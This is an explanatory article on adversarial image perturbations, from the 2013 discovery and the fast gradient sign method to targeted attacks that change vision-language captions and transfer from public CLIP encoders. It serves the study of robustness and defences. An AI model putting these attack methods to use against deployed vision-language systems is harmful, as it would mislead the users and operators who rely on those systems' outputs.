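# How small image perturbations fool neural networks, from classifiers to image captioners

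## Images, captioners and what counts as a small perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, or a specific answer the attacker chose. In 2013, researchers reported the effect in neural networks that classify images. They have since found it in captioners, which output a sentence describing a picture, and in vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that accept images as well as text. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical case. The captioner BLIP-2 correctly described a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair, but after small changes to the pixels, it captioned the same picture as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

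Attacks on learned systems predate those on image networks. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 survey by Serban, Poll and Visser, traces them to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the emails. Attackers could edit those emails as heavily as they liked. The attacks on image networks were surprising because they needed only small changes, so the definition of "small" matters.

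### An image as a list of numbers

A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Many image networks take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Software usually divides each number by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The network receives the image as a vector x of these numbers. A perturbation δ is a vector of the same length, and the perturbed image is x + δ.

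A norm turns such a list into a single length. Two of them matter most here:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The ℓ∞ norm is the biggest change to any one value, however many values change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm an experiment allows. A very common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which means no value may change by more than 8 on the 0–255 intensity scale.

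The two norms can disagree badly about what is small. Suppose every value moves by exactly 8/255, or about 0.031. The ℓ∞ length is 0.031, while the ℓ2 length is √150,528 × 0.031, or about 12.2. Now turn a single black pixel white and leave the rest alone. The ℓ2 length is only √3, about 1.7, but the ℓ∞ length is 1, some 32 times over the budget. A budget therefore means nothing until one knows the norm and the scale. (Papers often write "ε = 8" for 8/255.)

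A budget of 8/255 also permits far too many images to find a harmful one by trying each in turn. Each of the image's 150,528 values can take up to 17 levels, from 8 below the original to 8 above, which gives up to 17^150,528 permitted images, a number with about 185,000 digits.

### Logits, loss and the input gradient

What makes the search practical is calculus. A classifier's last layer outputs one raw score, or logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

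pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "bus" give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and is usually minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Here the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a bus.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside its layers, to reduce the loss over many images. It uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Back-propagation computes the gradient with the chain rule, working from the loss back through the layers. As the diagrams of Serban and colleagues show, the calculation can continue one step past the weights to give the input gradient, which lists how the loss changes with each pixel value.

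Suppose a linear model's score is w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the image x, and the gradient with respect to the pixels is w. Training adjusts the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas an attack changes one image and leaves the weights alone. An attacker who wants any wrong answer changes the pixels to increase the loss on the right answer, and one who wants "bus" changes them to reduce the loss on "bus". Gradient attacks differ mainly in how they take those steps and how they keep the perturbation within the size limit.

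### Threat models

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on what the attacker was allowed to know and do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to include a threat model in every study that specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

An attack is white-box if the attacker can read the model's weights, and so compute gradients, and black-box if not. A black-box system may return probabilities or only its top answer, and it may limit the number of queries. Without the weights, an attacker can estimate gradients from many queries, or compute the perturbation on a different model (the surrogate) and try it on the intended one (the victim). If the perturbation also fools the victim, it has transferred. Carlini and colleagues insist on testing defences under the white-box assumption because, as in cryptography,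 a defence that works only while its design stays secret is weak.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong output counts as success, and targeted if only one chosen output does. With a thousand classes, an untargeted attack on a given picture can succeed in 999 ways, compared with one for a targeted attack. The difference is harder to count for captioners, because a picture has many right captions and many wrong ones.

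The attacker is usually limited to perturbed images x′ that satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image. Researchers can measure robustness by fixing ε and finding the highest loss within that limit, or by finding the smallest perturbation that changes the answer and averaging its length over many images. Neither quantity can normally be computed for a large network, so researchers run the best attack they have. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs the network still answers correctly under that attack, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack may lower it.

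Random testing is no substitute for deliberately searching for failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

### How a captioner produces a sentence

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) introduced a captioner design that later captioners followed. An image encoder, which is a network first trained to classify images, turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers far shorter than the image. A decoder then takes the embedding and outputs a sentence one word at a time. At each step, it produces a logit for every word in its dictionary, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program picks a word and feeds it back into the decoder for the next step. A special stop word ends the sentence.

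The probability of a whole sentence y given an image x is then a product over its words:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₗ | y₁, …, yₗ₋₁, x)

Most current VLMs keep this formula, with a much larger decoder and the user's question added to what each word depends on.

A captioner can choose its words by greedy search, which takes the most probable word at each step, or by beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and drops the least probable ones at each step. Vinyals and colleagues kept 20 and found that greedy search scored about 2 points lower on BLEU, a metric explained below.

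The same decoder can score a supplied sentence. At each step, it receives the sentence's earlier words, rather than its own choices, and assigns a probability to the next word in the sentence. Suppose the sentence is "a red bus" and the probabilities are 0.6 for "a", 0.1 for "red" after "a", 0.5 for "bus" after "a red", and 0.8 for the stop word. Their product is 0.024, and the loss, the sum of their negative logarithms, is 3.73. Captioners are trained with this loss on sentences that people wrote.

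Calculating a given sentence's loss doesn't involve selecting words, so the calculation is differentiable, and an attacker can compute the loss gradient with respect to the input image for any sentence, true or absurd. But a sentence can score fairly well and still never be generated, because the decoder, when running freely, may select a different second word and produce a different caption. Greedy search reproduces the target exactly only if each target word is the top choice given the words before it.

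### CLIP and the shared image encoder

Encoders that began as classifiers were trained on a fixed list of categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained one from text instead. The resulting system, OpenAI's CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings have the same number of dimensions, so a picture and a sentence become points in one space. CLIP measures how close they are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

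The training data were 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step computed the similarity between every image and every text in a batch of N pairs, giving N × N numbers. These similarities, multiplied by a learned scale (the "temperature" setting), were the logits. The loss fell as the model gave higher probability to each image's own text among the N texts, and to each text's own image among the N images. N was 32,768, so every batch included over a billion wrong pairings whose similarity training tried to reduce.

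CLIP can classify images without further training by embedding the class names as text and picking the name whose embedding is closest to the image's. On the ImageNet benchmark, it matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

Radford and colleagues released CLIP's weights, which matters a good deal for attacks because anyone can download the encoder and compute gradients through it. Builders of VLMs often connect this encoder, or a close relative, to a language model. Few teams want to repeat training on that scale, and the encoder's embeddings already line up with language, as a VLM needs. Even if a VLM's language model is private, its image encoder may be much like a public one.

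The similarity between CLIP embeddings is also used as a metric, called the CLIP score. Scores can be low even when the image and text match. With one CLIP model, Zhao and colleagues got an average of 0.14 between target sentences and unrelated photographs, and 0.31 between the same sentences and images generated to match them.

### Scoring the outcome

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the stated goal. For example, if 87 of 100 perturbed images produce the target caption, the rate is 87%. The rate depends on whether success requires the exact sentence, a keyword or a similar meaning, and on whether the count excludes images that the model got wrong without any perturbation.

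When exact matching is too strict, researchers use scores from captioning, such as BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed for machine translation in *Bleu*. BLEU measures what share of the output's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference sentence. It combines these shares by a geometric mean and lowers the score if the output is too short. A word counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so repeating it further doesn't raise the score. For example, if the output is "a dog on a sofa" and the reference is "a dog sleeps on a sofa", all five words match and so do three of the four word pairs. BLEU-2, which uses only single words and pairs, is about 0.71 after the penalty for being one word short.

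In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed a score to reward informative words. CIDEr compares a generated caption with several human captions and weights each phrase by its rarity across the whole collection. If "on a" appears in the captions of half the images and "fire hydrant" in those of one image in 500, "fire hydrant" gets about nine times the weight.

Neither BLEU-4 nor CIDEr has a fixed value that counts as good. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) took an extra human caption for each test image and scored it against five others. The human captions scored 0.217 on BLEU-4, which uses runs of up to four words, and 0.854 on the usual CIDEr variant. (Many papers multiply both by 100.) *Show and Tell* had already reported a BLEU-4 of 27.7 on other images from the same collection. That is higher than the human score, but it shouldn't be taken to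 mean that its captions were better than people's. The scores are much more reliable for detecting a caption that belongs to another image, which is what a successful targeted attack seems to produce. Vedantam and colleagues compared pairs of human captions, one written for the right image and one for a random other image. BLEU-4 agreed with human judges on which fitted better in 97.7% of pairs, and CIDEr in 99.7%. When both captions were correct, agreement fell to 64.8% and 71.8%.

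### What people notice

The budget is meant to keep the picture looking the same, but it does so only roughly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the standard counterexample: hardly anyone can tell when a photograph has been slightly rotated or shifted, yet nearly every pixel value changes and the norm is large. A change with a small norm can also alter how the picture looks if it removes an edge that mattered. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

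Some researchers use learned distances instead. LPIPS, which *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) adopts, compares the activations two images produce in a trained network, using weights fitted to human judgements, though it still only approximates those judgements. *RAID* (2025), a set of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, and does not call even the smallest of these imperceptible.

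So how visible is 8/255? The studies that asked people do not agree:

- In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. They did poorly at the smallest budgets, spotted most perturbed images from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% at 8/255.
- *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used pairs of face photographs, one of them perturbed. People picked the wrong one 65% of the time at 4/255 (no better than guessing), 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255.
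- *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that people flagged 42% of its perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

The pictures, instructions and attacks all differed, and the attack alone makes a large difference. In a second test at 16/255, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* mixed images from four attack methods, and participants flagged 84% of one method's images and about 30% of another's. These percentages are not detection rates, because participants had to pick 20 of 40 images and all 40 were perturbed, which fixed the average at half. The test does rank the methods, and it shows that perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in how noticeable they are.

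A perturbation within the budget can also change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks on one unusually robust model did this "not infrequently" at 8/255. If a person also sees the other class in the changed picture, it is hard to call the model's answer a mistake.

A blunter objection is that an attacker may not care whether anyone notices. Often no person is watching, and as Serban and colleagues remark, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could just cover the sign. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly. They still use these budgets because they are exact, which lets two laboratories test the same claim, and because a model that fails under such a small budget will almost certainly fail under a larger one. This is a good reason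 to take successful attacks seriously, but it gives much less assurance about a model that passes the test.

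## The discovery of adversarial examples in 2013

Christian Szegedy and his colleagues, at Google, New York University and elsewhere, came across adversarial examples while trying to see what image networks had learned. As Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, the group searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes were almost invisible. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named the altered images adversarial examples. The same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used a similar gradient search to make a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7, and to get malicious PDF files past detectors. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against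 machine learning at test time* (2017), was posted online later.

### The smallest change that reaches a chosen class

Let f be the classifier, x an image with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and l the class the attacker wants. Writing r for the perturbation, Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range for an image. The attack is white-box and targeted. It has no fixed budget because the search tries to reduce the length of r.

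The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward because a label stays the same as the pixels change and then jumps, so it has no slope to follow. The loss for class l does have a slope, and the authors used it instead:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets the price of changing the image. If c is very large, the cheapest choice is to leave the image alone, and the label stays right. If c is tiny, the image reaches class l but changes more than it needs to. A line search therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c and looks for the shortest r that still produces the label l. (The paper asks for the smallest c that works, which seems to be a slip, since a smaller c allows a longer r. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the search as one for the c that gives the smallest distance.)

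For each c, the researchers ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, which helps it choose the next step. The box constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

If the loss were convex, shaped like a single bowl, the method would find the shortest perturbation exactly. But a neural network's loss has many dips, and the search can settle in the wrong one, so the distances in the paper are upper bounds on the shortest possible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the method was also slow enough to discourage people from training on its output. Researchers have since replaced it with faster and stronger attacks.

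### Ostriches and handwritten digits

The best-known pictures in the paper come from AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet. Each began as a randomly chosen photograph that AlexNet classified correctly, and was perturbed until AlexNet classified it as an ostrich. Over 64 examples, the average distortion, defined as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 intensity levels. A perturbation that changed every value by 8 levels, a common limit today, would be nearly five times as large.

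Besides AlexNet, the attack fooled a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights, which other researchers had trained without labels on some 10 million images from YouTube. The detector no longer recognized cars in slightly perturbed images. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that the search for such perturbations succeeded on every image tried, in every network studied.

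Most of the measurements come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Optimised perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%. Accuracy was bound to reach 0% because the search continued until each image was misclassified, so the important result is that the changes needed were only about a sixteenth the size of the noise.

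Geometry accounts for much of the gap. The noise has an ℓ2 length of about √784 = 28, and the optimised change has a length of about 1.8. But in 784 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular one, so typically only about 1/28 of the noise's length falls along the direction of the optimised change. The noise therefore moves a digit by about 1 unit in that direction, compared with 1.8 for the optimised change.

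Even so, 0.06 is about 16 intensity levels, roughly ten times the AlexNet figure, and changes of that size are visible on a plain black background. The digits are still easy to read, but "imperceptible" describes the changes to the photographs much better than the changes to the digits.

Szegedy and colleagues also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. In a classifier with no hidden layers, raising it from the lowest setting to the highest increased the average distortion needed to fool the classifier from 0.062 to 0.14, but test error rose from 7.4% to 20%. The vulnerability of such a simple model counts against explanations that rely on the complexity of deep networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues soon argued that linearity was the cause.

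### Trying the same images on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether perturbations fitted closely to one network would also fool others by feeding each MNIST classifier the images they had perturbed for the other classifiers. The resulting error rates must be compared with those on unperturbed images, because a poor classifier gets many of those wrong too. For example, the classifier with the heaviest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the images made for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unperturbed images, so the perturbations did not raise its error rate. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units made no errors on the clean training images but misclassified 6.6% of the same perturbed set. The 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of the images perturbed for the 200-unit network.

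All these classifiers had learned from the same digits, so the shared errors might have come from the shared data. To test this, the researchers split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B's hidden layers had 123 and 456 units. Each network misclassified about 2% of clean test digits. The table gives their error rates on perturbed test digits.

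| Change to the test digits | Size | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed on B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Computed on C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Computed on A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Computed on B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Computed on C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
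| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their minimal size, perturbations transfer weakly to a network trained on other digits. Those computed on A cause about four extra errors per hundred images on C. Enlarging the same perturbations to 0.1 raises C's error rate to 43%, while noise of that size barely affects it. Enlarged perturbations computed on B still fool C 22% of the time, even though the two networks have different designs and no training images in common.

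The jump makes sense because the search stops as soon as an image crosses A's boundary between two classes. If C's boundary lies a little further out, the image has not yet crossed it, but a longer step in the same direction crosses both. Minimal perturbations therefore understate how well attacks transfer. Biggio and Roli also object to minimal perturbations, since a real attacker would change the image as much as they could to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

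(Readers who check the paper will find two slips here. The printed formula for enlarging the perturbations would give them an ℓ2 length of 0.1, far shorter than the originals, and the authors call the step from 0.06 to 0.1 an increase of 40%, when it is about 67%. The sizes in the table are the ones that fit the results.)

This is thin evidence for a general claim. It comes from three small networks and one set of digits, and the paper has no transfer figures for AlexNet. The results are also uneven. C's perturbations fool B nearly twice as often as they fool A, so the results don't cleanly separate the effect of design from that of training data. They count any wrong answer, so they don't show whether a chosen wrong answer carries over to another network.

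Biggio and Roli claim that the first to show transfer were Biggio and colleagues, who trained a copy of a PDF detector on only 100 files and found that attacks computed on the copy worked almost as well on the original. But the copy used the same learning algorithm as the original, and its training labels came from the original. Szegedy and colleagues had shown transfer between models with much less in common, but they had no explanation for it. Later researchers have looked for one in the training data and in similarities between the functions that networks learn.

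The researchers saw a use for errors that several networks shared. They trained a small MNIST network with a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples mixed into its training data, and its test error fell below 1.2%. The error was 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The adversarial training helped only when they perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the images. These error rates are for unaltered digits, so they don't show whether the network had become harder to attack.

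### How far a network can stretch a small change

To see where the instability might come from, Szegedy and colleagues asked how much each layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. If φₖ is the function computed by layer k, its Lipschitz constant Lₖ is a number that satisfies, for every x and r,

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the limits multiply. A network with K layers can't enlarge a perturbation by more than

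L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where W is a weight matrix and b is an offset. When the input changes from x to x + r, the offset cancels and Wx + b changes by Wr. Replacing negative numbers with zero can't move two outputs further apart, so the layer's outputs differ by at most ‖Wr‖. This is at most ‖W‖‖r‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

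*Intriguing properties of neural networks* gives bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The paper doesn't give their product, which is about 790,000, leaving out the normalisation layers.

A large product of layer norms doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist. The network reaches that bound only if every layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can, and the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so their combined norm is 1.

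A small upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant, by contrast, guarantees some robustness. Suppose the right class leads the runner-up by m logits. A perturbation r can shrink that lead by at most √2 × L × ‖r‖, so no perturbation shorter than m/(√2L) can change the answer. With a lead of 10 and L = 1, the guarantee covers perturbations up to an ℓ2 length of about 7. With L = 790,000, it covers them only up to about 0.000009, which is over 400 times smaller than a change of one intensity level in a single pixel value.

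Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. A low L isn't enough to protect an image, however. Dividing the last layer's weights and offsets by 1,000 makes L a thousand times smaller, but it shrinks every lead by the same factor, so the same perturbations still change the classification. Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, found the whole explanation unpersuasive because a Lipschitz constant describes the network across all inputs, while adversarial examples depend on its behaviour near particular inputs. Szegedy and colleagues also said that the bounds don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

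### Rare but everywhere?

The paper ends with the question of how a network can do well on new images when almost every image has a misclassified near-copy. Its tentative explanation is that adversarial examples are so improbable that they hardly ever appear in a test set, yet dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies close to virtually every image.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier that behaves this way. It sorts numbers into positive and negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so testing it on random numbers would reveal no errors, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. They object that nothing explains why training would produce such a strange rule.

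The Lipschitz bound shows that the guess can't be literally true for these networks. With a finite L, any image that the network classifies correctly by a clear margin is surrounded by a small region with no errors, so the errors aren't dense. An image misclassified by a clear margin is surrounded by a similar region where the network makes the same mistake, so the errors take up nonzero volume, unlike the rational numbers.

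The remaining, looser idea is that adversarial examples lie in thin pockets scattered everywhere. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) points out that thickness matters in practice, because isolated points would be much less worrying than large connected regions. Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, moved a digit steadily along one adversarial direction and found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers. They also argued that fine pockets would make transfer very hard to explain, since different networks would need to have them in the same places. Their plot follows a single digit, but together with the transfer results it makes the pockets seem unlikely.

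The claim that adversarial examples are improbable hasn't held up well as a general rule either. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites a demonstration that they can also lie where the data are dense. Shalizi suggested a simpler explanation for why a network can do well on tests and still have adversarial examples. Even 10 million training images leave huge gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and training to do well on average doesn't require a network to behave smoothly inside those gaps.

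Errors can also be close to nearly everything without being scattered at all. Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give the example of a sphere in many dimensions: the points within a short distance of one half cover almost the whole sphere. For images with n pixel values, they proved that a member of a class that the classifier assigns to less than half of the space is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a mean squared change of γ, with probability at least

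1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

where U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere. If U stays moderate, the probability approaches 1 as n grows.

For real images, U is very large. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, estimated how small a region holds all the pictures of one class. For seed photographs of 96 × 96 pixels, their average figure implies a U of at least about e^80,000, while at γ = 0.0001 the exponential in the formula is only about e^−9. The guaranteed probability therefore falls far below zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound for such pictures. The estimate is rough because they had to create many altered copies of each photograph to make it, but the margin is enormous.

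Yet the attacks by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did get easier as resolution rose. For a ResNet-50 that classified images of seeds after denoising them, the root-mean-square change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from about 0.0084 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.0042 at 400 × 400. The researchers leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the input space combined with how images are distributed in it, or from the architecture of the networks.

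## The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to small perturbations mainly because they behave too much like linear models. Early guesses after the vulnerability was discovered in 2013 had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Linear models are easy to analyse, and the analysis led to an attack that needs only one gradient computation.

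### Many small changes add up

An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than one intensity level, so a sensible classifier shouldn't change its answer when no pixel value moves by more than that. To see why a linear one might, take a score w·x, where the weight vector w has n entries, and add a perturbation η to the image:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, no ηᵢ may be larger than ε in size. The term wᵢηᵢ is then at most ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The budget applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximise all the terms at once by choosing η = ε sign(w). If m is the average size of a weight, the score rises by

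w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels the image has, while its effect grows with n.

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 150,528. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the difference between two logits, that changes the odds between the two classes by a factor of about 36,000. If the same changes have random signs instead, most of the terms cancel, and the total is typically about εm√n, or 0.03. Both perturbations have the same length in either norm, but the aligned one moves the score about 388 times as far, a factor of √n.

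### One step along the gradient

A deep network isn't linear, but its loss J is roughly linear close to a given image x:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x)

Here ∇J is the input gradient. The second term is the same kind of sum as before, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same choice maximises it:

η = ε sign(∇J(x))

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε, except where the gradient is zero. It needs only one pass of back-propagation, so it is much faster than the 2013 attack.

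The researchers expected the linear approximation to hold well because designers make networks nearly linear so that they are easier to train. A common unit outputs max(0, z), which has two straight pieces. Each unit in a maxout network, the type used in many of the experiments, outputs the largest of several linear functions.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM isn't an approximation at all. Write the classes as y = 1 and y = −1. The loss is

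J(x) = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The image enters this formula only through y(w·x + b), and the loss rises whenever that quantity falls. The most harmful perturbation is therefore the one that lowers it most, which is −εy sign(w). The gradient of the loss is a positive number times −yw, so FGSM gives exactly that perturbation. The loss becomes

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes. (The version printed in the paper is right only for y = 1.) On handwritten 3s and 7s, a logistic regression model made 1.6% errors before the attack and 99% after it, at ε = 0.25.

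### Error rates and perturbation sizes

The most famous image from the paper is a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a gibbon with high confidence after one FGSM step, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Its ε of 0.007 amounted to one intensity level after GoogLeNet's rescaling of the pixels. The paper gives no error rate for ImageNet, however. Its error rates come from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

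| Classifier | Images | ε | Errors after FGSM | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The MNIST perturbations are easy to see, because an ε of 0.25 is about 64 intensity levels, eight times the common budget of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 images were rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation and can't be compared directly with budgets on the 0–1 scale.

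The RBF (radial basis function) network is the least linear of the four. Its units respond strongly only to images near a stored pattern, so its confidence drops sharply when a perturbation moves an image away from that pattern. It still misclassifies more than half of the perturbed digits, and it generalises poorly. The researchers tried to build deeper networks with similar units, but those that resisted perturbation had high error even on their training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

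### Cheap adversarial training and the noise controls

FGSM was fast enough to run at every training step. The researchers trained a maxout network on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its perturbed version:

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε sign(∇J(x)))

They recomputed the perturbation against the current network throughout training. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. After they enlarged the network, its test error on ordinary digits averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training.

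Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped. As a control, the researchers trained one network on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another on images with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. These networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM images, respectively. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noise almost never produces a difficult training example.

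A second control used L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁ to the loss. This penalty resembles the ε‖w‖₁ term in the formula for logistic regression. But that term is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the model classifies an image correctly by a wide margin, while the weight decay penalty remains. A coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε used in adversarial training, left the maxout network with over 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients didn't improve its test error.

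The 17.9% figure was too optimistic, because the researchers tested the network with the same one-step attack they had trained it on. In their own transfer tests, images perturbed against the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than images perturbed using its own gradients. This hints at a problem, because an attacker who can read the network's gradients should do at least as well as one who can't. Wiyatno and colleagues report that later researchers traced the apparent robustness of this kind of training to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful for finding its adversarial examples, although the examples still exist.

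### What linearity says about transfer

The linear account also gave the first explanation of why the same perturbation can fool several networks. If the loss is close to linear, the direction of a perturbation matters much more than the point it reaches. A direction computed on one network will raise a second network's loss if it has a positive dot product with the second network's gradient, and a large enough step will then cause an error. In the single-digit plot by Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned earlier, the logits did change almost linearly along the FGSM direction.

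Averaging over networks didn't remove the shared weakness. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, misclassified 91.1% of images perturbed against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of images perturbed against just one member.

The researchers proposed that different networks often give the same wrong answer because they all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. They perturbed digits to fool a deep maxout network, then showed the digits to a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The RBF network agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time when both erred.

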